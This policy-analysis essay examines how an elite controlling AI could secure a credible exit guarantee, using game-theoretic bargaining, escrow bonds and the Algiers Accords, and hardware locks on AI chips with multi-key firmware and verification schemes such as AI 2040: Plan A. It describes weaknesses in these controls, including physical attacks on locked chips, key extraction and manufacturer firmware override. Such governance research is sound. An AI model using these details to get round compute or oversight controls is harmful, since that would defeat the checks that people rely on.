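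If the elite is sure to notice a breach and end the agreement, the government keeps its word when δv/(1 − δ) ≥ G. This is Telser's rule for a constant yearly benefit. With a gain from breach (G) of 30 and a yearly benefit (v) of 5, a government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values the future benefits at 45 and keeps its promise. At 0.8, it values them at only 20 and breaks the promise. The minimum discount factor for keeping the promise is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the elite notices only three breaches in four, the expected loss from a breach falls by a quarter. For the government with a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is then about 34, which is just enough to deter a breach that gains 30.

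Politicians also have to allow for the chance of losing office. A government that weights next year at 0.9, but has only an 80% chance of still being in power, has an effective discount factor of 0.72, so the future is worth about 13 to it. North makes the same point about monarchs, who found confiscation more attractive when a war or a fiscal crisis shortened their horizons.

Self-enforcement requires the elite to supply something each year that it could withhold. If it hands over its models and data centres permanently, v drops to zero and so does the value of the future, however patient the government is. The elite could still end the agreement, but the government would lose nothing if it did.

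A good record before the handover doesn't help much either. Leskelä, who writes about bargaining between AI systems, argues that when stakes rise over time, most parties will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. The stakes may also be highest when a party expects few or no further dealings. An opposition that kept its word through two years of talks has therefore revealed little about what it will do once it controls the data centres.

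A staged handover can make an exit guarantee self-enforcing only if the elite has something of lasting value to supply or neither side knows which stage will be the last. Suppose the elite plans to transfer ten data centres one at a time and stop if the government breaks a promise. After the tenth transfer, the elite has nothing left to withhold, so the government can break its promise freely. An elite that foresees this keeps the tenth data centre. That makes the ninth transfer the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier one, so the elite transfers none.

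Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a long-term relationship in which one party can commit to the current deal and the other can renege on it. In every efficient sequence of deals, the terms eventually become the best available for the party that can renege. By analogy, a staged exit would save the best terms for the government, which can renege, until later. The government would then always have something to lose by reneging, and the elite's share would shrink over time.

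### Five tests for any device

After a complete handover, whoever breaks the guarantee no longer loses the benefits of continued dealings, so a device has to impose a loss instead. Five tests help to judge whether a device would do so.

1. It survives the transfer of power. Anything that works through the elite's own control of the police, the courts or the data centres stops working on the day of the exit.
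2. Breach can be observed. Whoever imposes the penalty needs to know that the government has broken its word, and the government needs to expect them to know.
3. The penalty does not depend on anyone the new government controls. It could replace a judge or threaten an engineer. Foreign protectors are not automatically safer, since, as Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, points out, a country that has granted a former ruler asylum can have reasons to go back on it.
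4. The parties cannot easily undo it. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* presents Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that the same rule has very different effects when a sovereign can readily revise it and when he can't. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, are blunt about the difficulty: "what humans devise they may revise".
5. It binds the elite as well. The new government needs protection against a hidden copy of a model or an attempt to return to power.

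Some breaches are hard to recognise. Everyone can see a trial, but a run of tax audits might be persecution or ordinary administration. Watson distinguishes between what the parties themselves can see and what they can prove to an outside enforcer, and gives the example of a worker who chooses among three projects. The best one takes effort equivalent to 11 in pay and earns his manager 19. An easy one takes 1 and earns 7, and a showy one takes 22 and earns 28. The manager sees his choice, but a court sees only a signal, which is high half the time for the best project, a quarter of the time for the easy one and always for the showy one. No bonus for a high signal would get him to choose the best project, because he prefers the easy one if the bonus is below 40 and the showy one if it is above 22. Similarly, a guarantee that punished only arrests could push a hostile government towards other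 kinds of harassment.

Binding the elite is partly in its own interest, because the other side would otherwise refuse the deal. If a failed attempt to regain power forfeits the guarantee, a former elite that trusts the guarantee has much to lose by trying. But if the guarantee protects its members whatever they do, they lose nothing by failing, so even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

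Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the ability to make credible promises may also bring the ability to make credible threats. An elite that could use a commitment device to guarantee its exit might also be able to use one to commit to sabotage unless it got better terms.

### Renegotiation after a breach

Punishment often hurts both sides, and by the time it is due the breach has already happened. Suppose the settlement shuts down the country's main data centres for a year if the government jails a former leader. The shutdown would cost the government 40 and the former elite, who still own shares in the data centres, 10. After the arrest, both sides would rather cancel the shutdown, which would save them 50 in total. If they split the saving equally, the government pays the elite 15 and the data centres stay on.

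A government that foresees this expects to lose 15 instead of 40. Even with a 0.75 chance of having to pay, its expected loss is about 11, so it makes the arrest. If the two sides always split the saving equally, the government would have to lose 90 from the shutdown before the threat deterred it. Relationships that depend on repeated dealings have the same weakness, because ending a profitable one hurts both parties and they may prefer to make up.

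Watson's model excludes contracts that destroy money or send it to a third party, because the parties would agree to cancel the obligation once it fell due. A payment from one party to the other is harder to renegotiate away. If the government forfeits a deposit of 40 to the elite, the elite has no reason to give it back for anything less than 40. But the elite then profits from a breach and may try to provoke or fake one, which makes reliable observation more important.

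Another remedy is to take the decision away from the two parties. An independent body might refuse to cancel the penalty, although a body that the penalty would also harm might prefer to let a breach pass. The penalty could instead be automated. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI systems. They add that mistakes then become much harder to correct. An automatic system might misread an arrest for drunk driving as a breach and shut down data centres that hospitals rely on, and no one could stop it because it was designed to prevent renegotiation.

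### The dilemma of retained power

A departing army can defend its bargain because it keeps the means to intervene again, as Sutter also argues. An AI-controlling elite that kept enough power to defend its guarantee would not have fully left, while one that kept none would depend on the device for its safety. Suppose that an elite with all its former power could inflict a loss of 80 on a government that breaks its promise, and that this loss falls in proportion to the power it gives up. If the government would gain 30 from breaking its promise and the chance of punishment is 0.75, the loss must be at least 40 to deter it, so the elite must keep at least half its power. A device that adds a loss of 20 reduces the share it must keep to a quarter, and one that adds 40 reduces it to zero. An imperfect device could therefore still be useful by reducing how much power the elite needs to keep.

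Retained AI systems would probably be a worse safeguard than soldiers. An army in its barracks can threaten a coup without running the country. A powerful AI system is hard to keep for defence alone, since its owners could also use it to make money, do research or attack computer networks. If other people's systems kept improving, the elite would also have to keep developing its own to preserve their deterrent value. It would then have given up little power, because it would still be building the most powerful AI.

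Moving the power into a device doesn't end the conflict over who holds it. An elite that relies on the device will want a say in who holds the keys, who writes the software and who decides whether a breach has occurred. With enough influence over those choices, it would keep some of the power it was supposed to give up. The new government would have an equally strong reason to seek that influence, because it could then break the promise without facing the penalty.

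## Assets held in escrow

A new government has less reason to break an exit guarantee if doing so means losing a valuable asset held by a third party. An asset in escrow can serve as a bond, a deposit that its owner gets back only by keeping a promise.

### Two bonds for one exit

Suppose a new government deposits gold worth 60 with a bank in a neutral country before an AI-controlling elite hands over power. The contract names a panel of arbitrators and lists what counts as a breach, such as arresting a protected person for something done before the exit, or seizing property the elite was allowed to keep. If the panel finds a breach, the bank gives the gold away as the contract directs. If the term ends without such a finding, the gold goes back to the government. With the 0.75 chance of punishment used earlier, the government expects to lose 45 by breaking its promise, which is more than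 the 30 it would gain.

Members of the elite could also post a bond against returning to power, such as shares they would forfeit if they kept a hidden copy of a model or joined a coup. This bond is weaker in that a successful coup may give the elite enough control to get its shares back, so the bond mainly punishes failure. Suppose regaining power is worth 40 more to the elite than retirement, and the elite loses only a bond of 60 if an attempt fails. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60%. If regaining power is worth 120 more, that threshold falls to one in three.

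The government's bond is harder to fund, because until the exit the elite controls the treasury and the opposition may own very little. The elite could fund it by placing some of its company's shares in escrow for the state. The state would collect the dividends every year and lose the shares if it broke its promise.

### Why the plain daughter makes the better hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson called such deposits hostages. In *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983), he studied a supplier who can build a specialised plant that is useless to any other customer. The buyer finds out only later how much he wants the goods. In an invented example, the plant costs 30 to build and 20 to run, and the supplier charges 50. If the goods turn out to be worth 35 to the buyer, he cancels and the supplier loses the 30 already spent, so a supplier who expects this won't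 build the plant.

If the buyer hands over a hostage worth 30 at the start, cancelling costs him 30. Going ahead costs him only 15, because he pays 50 for goods worth 35 to him, so he buys. He cancels only when the goods are worth less than 20 to him, when making them would be a waste anyway. An elite's exit resembles the specialised plant because the elite can't recover what it put in if the other side pulls out.

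A supplier holding a hostage it would like to keep has a reason to claim that the buyer broke the deal. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one away as a hostage. He does better to send the plain one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The king has just as much reason to honor the deal, since he loves her as much as her sister. But a hostage nobody else values gives the holder no compensation if the deal fails.

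Gold is a bad asset to hold in escrow, because an elite that stood to receive it might provoke or fake a breach. The government could instead deposit something that it needs and retired rulers don't, such as its right to run public services on AI systems hosted abroad. After a breach, though, the government and the former rulers would probably renegotiate and restore the services for a small payment.

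Giving the forfeited gold to an outside charity could avoid both problems. The elite would not profit from a breach, and the charity would have no reason to return the gold. It would have to be a charity the government didn't care about, because a government might not mind losing its gold to, for example, a fund for the old regime's victims.

### The Algiers Accords

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans, and neither government trusted the other to go first. Algeria mediated a settlement and set out the terms in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), usually called the Algiers Accords. This deal was between states, so it is only an analogy for elite exits, but it shows how escrow can work between enemies.

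The United States first moved Iranian gold, cash and securities worth $7.955 billion into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once that bank confirmed that the money had arrived, Iran had to let the 52 Americans go. The money would be released to Iran when the Algerian government certified that all of them had left the country safely. Until then, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and the money would return to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and the Americans got out before the 72 hours ended, Iran would still be paid. The Americans left on 20 January.

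Under the terms, Iran received about $2.87 billion of the sum straight away. Another $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay off loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow for other bank debts and disputes.

This part of the deal had to hold for only a few days, but the Accords also created a security account that had to last as long as American companies and citizens had claims against Iran. Half of the money from banks inside the United States went into the account until it held $1 billion. If paying claims took the balance below $500 million, Iran had to refill it to that level. Iran would get back whatever was left once every award against it had been paid.

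A new court in The Hague, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, decided the claims. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three, including the president. Courts in any country could enforce its awards. In return, the United States agreed to end the lawsuits against Iran in US courts.

Iran refilled the account for many years. On 5 November 1992, some large awards reduced it to about $254 million, and Iran stopped refilling it. The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal the following September, and the tribunal ruled more than seven years later, in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). Iran argued that the account had paid every award so far and still held enough, because the two remaining private claims were for at most $62 million before interest. The United States replied that the treaty required a balance of $500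 million whatever the remaining claims were worth. The tribunal agreed with the United States, pointing out that the two governments could have written a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid its debts but had not.

Yet the tribunal declined to order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. It also refused the Americans' other request, to pay any money they owed Iran into the account until it was full again. By then Iran had been in breach for eight years with no penalty beyond the finding.

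The money already in the account served its purpose through two decades of hostility, but further deposits depended on Iran's willingness to keep its promise. Iran had a reasonable case that the extra money was unnecessary, and it pledged to top up the account if an award required it. If an exit guarantee relied on later deposits, every future government could make a similar argument.

The Accords also covered the property of Iran's last shah, who had fled in 1979 and died in 1980. The United States promised to freeze any property in the country that his estate or close relatives controlled, once Iran had sued them for it. It also promised to collect information about the property for Iran, and to tell American courts that two common legal objections did not bar Iran's claims. Iran still had to win its cases, but the United States had made these promises to settle a different dispute, in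 talks where the shah's family was not represented.

### Russia's reserves in Belgium

A custodian can also change the terms by itself. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves held in its territory. About €210 billion is still frozen, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia had placed this money as savings with a foreign institution it expected to stay neutral, and had never pledged it as a bond.

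Member states originally had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* removed that deadline. The ban on transfers now lasts until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough to rebuild, and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. Until then, no judgment Russia wins over the ban can take effect in the EU.

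The regulation does not change who owns the reserves. But as Russia's bonds mature, cash builds up on Euroclear's books, and under the regulation this cash does not belong to the Russian central bank. Euroclear invests the cash, and by October 2026 it had passed about €8 billion of the proceeds to the EU for Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026).

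Lawyers disagree about whether the EU had the power to freeze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is foreign policy, and that the Council stretched an economic emergency power to avoid needing unanimity. In March 2026, the bank asked the EU's General Court to review the regulation, as Global Sanctions reported in *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). It has also sued Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles. A court there ruled in the bank's favour in May, and Euroclear's appeals failed, according to the Russian news agency Interfax in *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026).

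Even so, the EU has not confiscated the reserves. A plan to lend Ukraine money against them failed in December 2025 because Belgium, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia objected, and the EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion. *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission also offered other lenders guarantees from the reserves' future profits. Ukraine would repay the EU only after Russia had paid for the damage. On 2 December Russia's foreign ministry repeated that Russia would pay no reparations, according to *La Russie rejette les réparations pour l'Ukraine et fragilise le prêt* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The reserves were therefore still frozen in early December, with no sign that they would soon be released.

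A departing elite could take some comfort from this. After nearly five years of war, and with Ukraine badly short of money, the EU still hadn't touched the principal, partly because a custodian that confiscates deposits may lose its other customers. But still owning frozen money would not much help an elite that needed it to live on. Holding the assets may also cost the custodian money. Euroclear's direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's response came to €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, most of it set aside for claims in Russian courts. A bank with branches in the elite's home country would face the same kind of pressure.

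Russia's foreign reserves did not deter it from invading Ukraine. Probably nobody had warned Moscow clearly enough beforehand that it would lose access to them. With a bond, the party that posted it would at least know in advance how much it would lose by breaching the agreement.

### What smart contracts add

Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs like The DAO's, could take over part of the custodian's job. Both sides could read the rules and check that the deposit was there, and no bank manager or foreign minister could quietly delay a payment. But the operators of a blockchain can agree to override a contract, as Ethereum's and Sui's did. Smart contracts also protect only assets that exist on the blockchain, so a digital token for a data centre is worth nothing if the local courts refuse to recognise it.

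A larger difficulty is that software can't determine whether a prosecution breached the guarantee. It can check a date or a payment by itself, but someone has to report that the police have arrested a former leader, and someone has to judge whether the charge concerns protected acts or a later crime. Programmers call a source of such reports an oracle. Algeria played this role in 1981, and its task was easy because it only had to confirm whether 52 hostages had left Iran.

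The people who report whether a breach occurred effectively decide the case, so both sides have reason to bribe them. Suppose there are five reporters and the program acts on whatever any three agree on. A government that stands to lose 60 would gain by paying three of them to deny a breach, as long as each bribe was below 20. If the elite received the forfeited money, it could afford the same bribes to have them report a breach that never happened. Adding reporters would raise the cost of bribery but also slow agreement when the facts were unclear.

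The program also needs a rule for what happens when no report arrives. If it forfeits the bond only when it receives a report of a breach, the government can keep its money by intimidating the reporters. If it instead requires a yearly certificate that the promise still holds, intimidation no longer helps the government, but a lost key or a reporter's death could forfeit the bond by accident. A grace period and substitute reporters would reduce that risk, but they would also bring back the human discretion that the program was supposed to remove.

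### What an AI-controlling elite could deposit

Shares in an AI company are the obvious choice, because they could be worth a great deal and a foreign bank can hold them. But the state where the company operates could still destroy their value while the bank holds them, by nationalising the data centres, withdrawing a licence or moving public contracts to a rival.

Founders often have special shares whose extra votes matter greatly to them. If those votes lapse when the shares change hands, the shares are close to ideal collateral, because they are worth much less to anyone who seizes them than to the founder. They are best suited to a bond posted by the elite itself, but a founder who can still cast the votes while the shares are in escrow has not given up control.

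The holder of a right to part of the company's revenue would not need to help run the company. But managers can shift income to another firm, and a government that regulates prices can reduce the company's revenue. The contract would need independent accounts and a broad definition of revenue.

The state where chips are located can seize and use them unless hardware locks require outside approval. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. Losing a cluster might be serious in the year of the exit but minor five years later, so chips would suit a short handover better than a promise meant to last for decades.

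A copy of a model is the riskiest deposit because the holder could copy it again without leaving a trace, and returning the deposited copy would not undo that. It also makes a poor hostage because it is valuable to almost anyone. The elite could instead offer the government access over a network and cut off that access after a breach, but the elite would still be running the model. An independent operator could run it for both sides, though the government would lose less from a cutoff as rival models improved.

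### When the temptation outgrows the bond

All of these assets share a further problem in an economy that AI is changing quickly. The bond of 60 deters a breach only while the government would gain less than 45 from it. The gain starts at 30, but much of it may be the elite's remaining wealth, which could grow fast. If the gain rises by 30% a year, it is 39 after one year and about 51 after two. It passes 45 after

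ln(45/30) / ln(1.3) ≈ 1.5 years.

Doubling the bond to 120 makes it last only about 2.6 years longer. To last ten years, the bond would have to start at about 550. To last forty, it would have to start at about 1.4 million, or 24,000 times the original bond.

Assuming that the whole gain grows is probably too harsh. Suppose half of the 30 comes from putting the old rulers on trial and stays constant, and the other half comes from seizing their property and grows at 30% a year. The bond then lasts about 2.6 years instead of 1.5. Limiting how much wealth the elite may keep would help more, because the gain from seizing it would stop growing.

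Another remedy is to index the bond so that it grows with the gain from a breach. The simplest way is to deposit an asset whose value rises on its own. The table shows how long the original bond of 60 would deter a breach if the full gain grew by 30% a year.

| Yearly growth of the deposited asset | How long the bond works |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 5.1 years |
| 25% | 10.3 years |
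| 30% | No limit |

Gold or government debt would be unlikely to keep pace with the elite's wealth for long. Shares in the AI industry might, since whatever made the elite richer would tend to raise their price too. But if the breach is the seizure of the elite's company, the share price may collapse just as the bond falls due. If the price halves, the expected loss from a bond of 60 is 22.5, which is too little to deter a gain of 30 even on the first day. The bond would have to start at 80 to match that gain, and higher to leave any margin. Shares in foreign AI companies would hold their value better, but their price might then drift away from the elite's wealth.

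The government could also add money every year to keep pace with the gain from a breach, depositing 18 after the first year and about 23 after the second. If it always paid, the bond would still deter a breach, since even just before the first payment the gain is 39 and the expected loss 45. Two years between payments would be too long. The contract could treat a missed payment as a breach, which is much easier to prove than political persecution. But Iran's refusal to refill the security account was easy to prove too, and no penalty followed. The forfeit would therefore have to be automatic, but then a government that missed a payment in a recession would lose the whole bond without having harmed anyone.

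Indexing works best when the bond consists of the same asset that the government is tempted to seize. For every three shares the elite keeps, it could place four in escrow for the state. If the government seized the three, it would have a 0.75 chance of losing the four, which is an expected loss of three. The government's expected loss would then equal its gain at any share price, provided that seizing the elite's shares is the only temptation. The elite would have to give up at least four-sevenths of its holding, and more if the government also wanted to put it on trial.

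This would still fail if the government could take over the company's data centres directly. It would then need neither block of shares, so losing the four in escrow would be no penalty.

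## Verifiable shared control of computing power

A government that takes over a company's data centres gains much less if the chips inside won't run without other people's approval. Several research groups are designing chips with such locks. Most of these groups intend the locks for treaties between states, so using them to protect a departing elite extends the idea by analogy.

Compute (the specialised chips and data centres that run AI systems) suits this purpose better than most things an elite might hand over. A chip, unlike a trained model, can be in only one place. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure compute, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have much of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that training large models takes buildings and a lot of electricity, which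 makes it easier to detect, and that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips.

### Output, ownership and the off switch

The parties to an exit could share the computers' output. For example, the former elite might keep a tenth of the computing hours for its businesses, though whoever runs the data centre could normally cut off its access. The parties could instead share ownership and split the profits, but a part-owner living abroad still couldn't stop the government from sending soldiers into the data centre.

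Sharing the power to switch data centres off is more promising. Someone who can only stop a data centre can't use it to run a surveillance system or fight a war. A former elite could therefore keep a way to punish a breach of the guarantee without keeping the means to govern. It would still have a lot of leverage over a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on AI.

### How a locked chip works

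*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which pairs each AI chip, or a small group of them, with a second computer called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out and block the chip if its rules require that. The design would be public so that rivals could check it for back doors.

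A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to break in, a separate circuit erases the secrets stored inside, including a private key.

The guarantee processor uses that key to sign statements about what the chip is and what it has done, a process called attestation. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only a device holding the private key can produce one. Devices can also combine their statements, so a data centre could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.

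The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. With a quorum, the device installs a rule change only if it has valid signatures from a required number of key holders. The firmware could also expire, perhaps every three months, and the chip would then stop until it received an update.

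Erasing the private key reveals tampering because the chip can no longer sign anything, but the chip can still compute. An optional stronger response destroys the chip, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking how someone has used the chips, since it deters anyone who wants to cheat in secret. But a promise about future use needs a device that disables the chip, because otherwise someone who no longer minded getting caught could remove the lock and keep using the chip. A government that breaks an exit guarantee may well do it openly, for instance by arresting a former leader on television, so an elite would need the stronger response.

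Nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely, so an outsider who wants to stop the chips has to withhold the next update and wait for the current firmware to expire. A shorter expiry interval would bring the penalty sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. As with escrow, people still have to judge whether there has been a breach.

### Five keys

Suppose five keys control a country's AI chips after an exit. The former elite holds one, the new government holds two, and two guarantors hold one each. The rules on the chips reserve a tenth of the computing hours for the elite's businesses and require a renewal every three months. The government wants to delete both rules.

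If three keys are enough, the government needs the help of only one guarantor. But it has no veto, because the elite and the two guarantors could impose new rules on it. If four keys are needed, the government needs the help of both guarantors, or of one guarantor and the elite. It also has a veto, since any four keys include at least one of its own. The elite has a veto only if all five keys are needed.

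| Keys needed | Who can change the rules without the elite | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The government and one guarantor, or both guarantors and one government key holder | Any three key holders |
| 4 | The government and both guarantors together | Any two key holders, such as the government, or the elite and one guarantor |
| 5 | Nobody | Any single key holder, including the elite |

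Suppose each guarantor has a 20% chance of agreeing to a breach, independently of the other, and the elite never agrees. At a threshold of three, the government gets the help it needs with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The elite's protection is therefore 64% reliable, below the 71% it needed to leave in the original example. At four, the government succeeds only 4% of the time, and at five it never does. If the guarantors are allies, or depend on the same trade with the country, their decisions won't be independent, and the government's chance of success at four will be higher than 4%.

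High thresholds also make it harder to fix genuine problems. If each of five keys has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the chips urgently need a security fix, the fix fails about 0.1% of the time when three keys are required, 2.3% when four are required and 23% when all five are required.

Expiring firmware makes the threshold matter even more, because anyone who can block a renewal can stop the chips. If renewal required five keys, the elite could shut down the country's AI every three months by doing nothing, whether or not the government had broken its promise. If it required four, the elite would need one guarantor to join it, and if it required three, the elite would need both.

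The number of keys required affects how well the lock deters a breach. Suppose, as before, that someone detects a breach 90% of the time, and that each guarantor then has a five in six chance of acting, independently of the other. If three keys are required, both guarantors must withhold their signatures, so the chance of punishment is 0.9 × 25/36, or about 0.63. The government would have to lose 48 from the shutdown to be deterred from a breach that gains it 30. If four keys are required, one guarantor is enough, so the chance of punishment rises to about 0.88 and a loss of 35 would be sufficient.

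One compromise is to require four of the five keys to renew the firmware and all five to change the rules that protect the elite. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different updates, but it also allows an update to change how the device accepts later updates. If four keys were enough to change that part of the firmware, their holders could remove the five-key requirement and then the elite's protection. Lowering a threshold must therefore require at least as many keys as the threshold itself. This doesn't settle the moral question of whether future voters should have to accept an elite veto.

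### What engineers can build

No one has built a complete flexHEG system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the hardware into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

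Adding the lock to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one such version in under two years. However, an attacker may find an added device easier to remove than a built-in one.

A firmware change might be faster still. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. But many chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so the manufacturer would in effect hold a key that could override the other five. A government with power over the manufacturer could use that key to release the chips.

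Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale, from ready to use to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now, and so is software that recognises AI training from patterns such as power use. This software has reached 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The tools that treaties most need, including on-chip meters and hardware that enforces rules, are the least mature. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware.

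Ansari also describes replacing the single guarantee processor with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling part of its logic. Each block uses up an allowance as the chip works and needs a new licence to continue. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single sealed boundary around them.

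Physical attacks are the main worry. Petrie and Aarne explain that a carefully timed disturbance to the power supply can make a chip unprotected against this attack accept unauthorised firmware. An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could also sign false statements in the chip's name. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. After an exit, the attacker would be a state with the chips in its own buildings and years to study them.

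Ansari argues that hardware should reveal tampering, as seals and inspections do in nuclear monitoring, because perfect protection is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose members want to know who cheated, but it is not enough for an exit guarantee that relies on locking the chips as its penalty. A government that no longer needs the elite's cooperation could accept the evidence against it and keep using the chips.

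Some newer designs don't need a chip that both sides trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in a data centre. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspector only a signed fingerprint of each one. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the operator has to enter them into a secure system that checks them and discloses only what both sides agreed. The fingerprints prevent the operator from changing a record after the inspector has asked for it.

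Random checks can be effective even when they are rare. If an operator falsifies k records and the inspector checks each record with probability f, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is checked, an operator who falsifies 3,000 records gets caught about 95% of the time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same approach, with the checking done in rooms cut off from outside networks. The equipment that copies the traffic still needs work. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about splitting the optical signals and mass-producing the hardware, and calls for demonstrations and pilots. These systems would help a guarantor observe a breach on the chips, but recording traffic doesn't stop a chip from running, so the penalty would have to come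 from somewhere else.

### The scheme in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed published plan for shared control of compute is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each checks that the other complies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the checks work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They find existing chips through customer records and by searching for very large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. The plan estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced, and the monitoring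 technology would take one to two years to prepare.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives similar figures. It estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

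Plan A also includes a penalty called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, argues that each side would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them. Both would fall back on smaller reserves of chips, sized to match the balance of power before the deal. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running, much like the renewals in the five-key example.

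### Why anyone would keep the deal

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show that a state has broken an agreement, but gives the state no reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the first declarations of how many chips exist, and whoever settles disputes. He also doubts the schedule, because the plan calls for covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, while its own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

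The penalty is meant to deter cheating, but a country might not carry it out. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses what China would do if it caught the United States cheating. China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would do enormous economic damage and might not help China catch up, because the Americans could already have copied their best models elsewhere. If the United States expects China to hold back, the threat won't deter it. Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the penalty without human approval.

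Someone might also be tempted to use the lever for other purposes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario where China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China might then trigger the destruction on purpose, because it would lose less. The essay also criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before they reach that point.

A co-author of the scenario replied in the comments that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest better procedures. Another answer is that the deal doesn't have to last very long. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's creators want to achieve their aims within a decade or two, because they expect any agreement of this kind to fall apart eventually. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance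 of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years.

That may be acceptable for a treaty meant to buy time, but it would be too unreliable for an elite that needs a 71% chance of the promise lasting ten years. A 50% chance over ten years means a risk of failure of about 6.7% a year, roughly twice what that elite could accept.

A former elite that owns no share of the data centres loses little when they stop, so its threat to withhold a signature is more believable than China's threat in Plan A to wreck its own economy. But with a threshold of four, the elite also needs a guarantor to withhold a signature, and a guarantor that trades with the country may not want to. The elite might also sell its signature back to the government, as in the earlier example of the cancelled shutdown.

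Power would also shift after an exit as the country bought more chips. Suppose the government would lose 80 if all its AI chips stopped, and that deterring a breach takes a loss of 40, as before. At least half the chips must then have locks. If all of them have locks on the day of the exit, but the country then doubles its total every year by adding ordinary chips, the locked share falls to half after one year and a quarter after two, so the penalty becomes too small to deter a breach soon after the first year.

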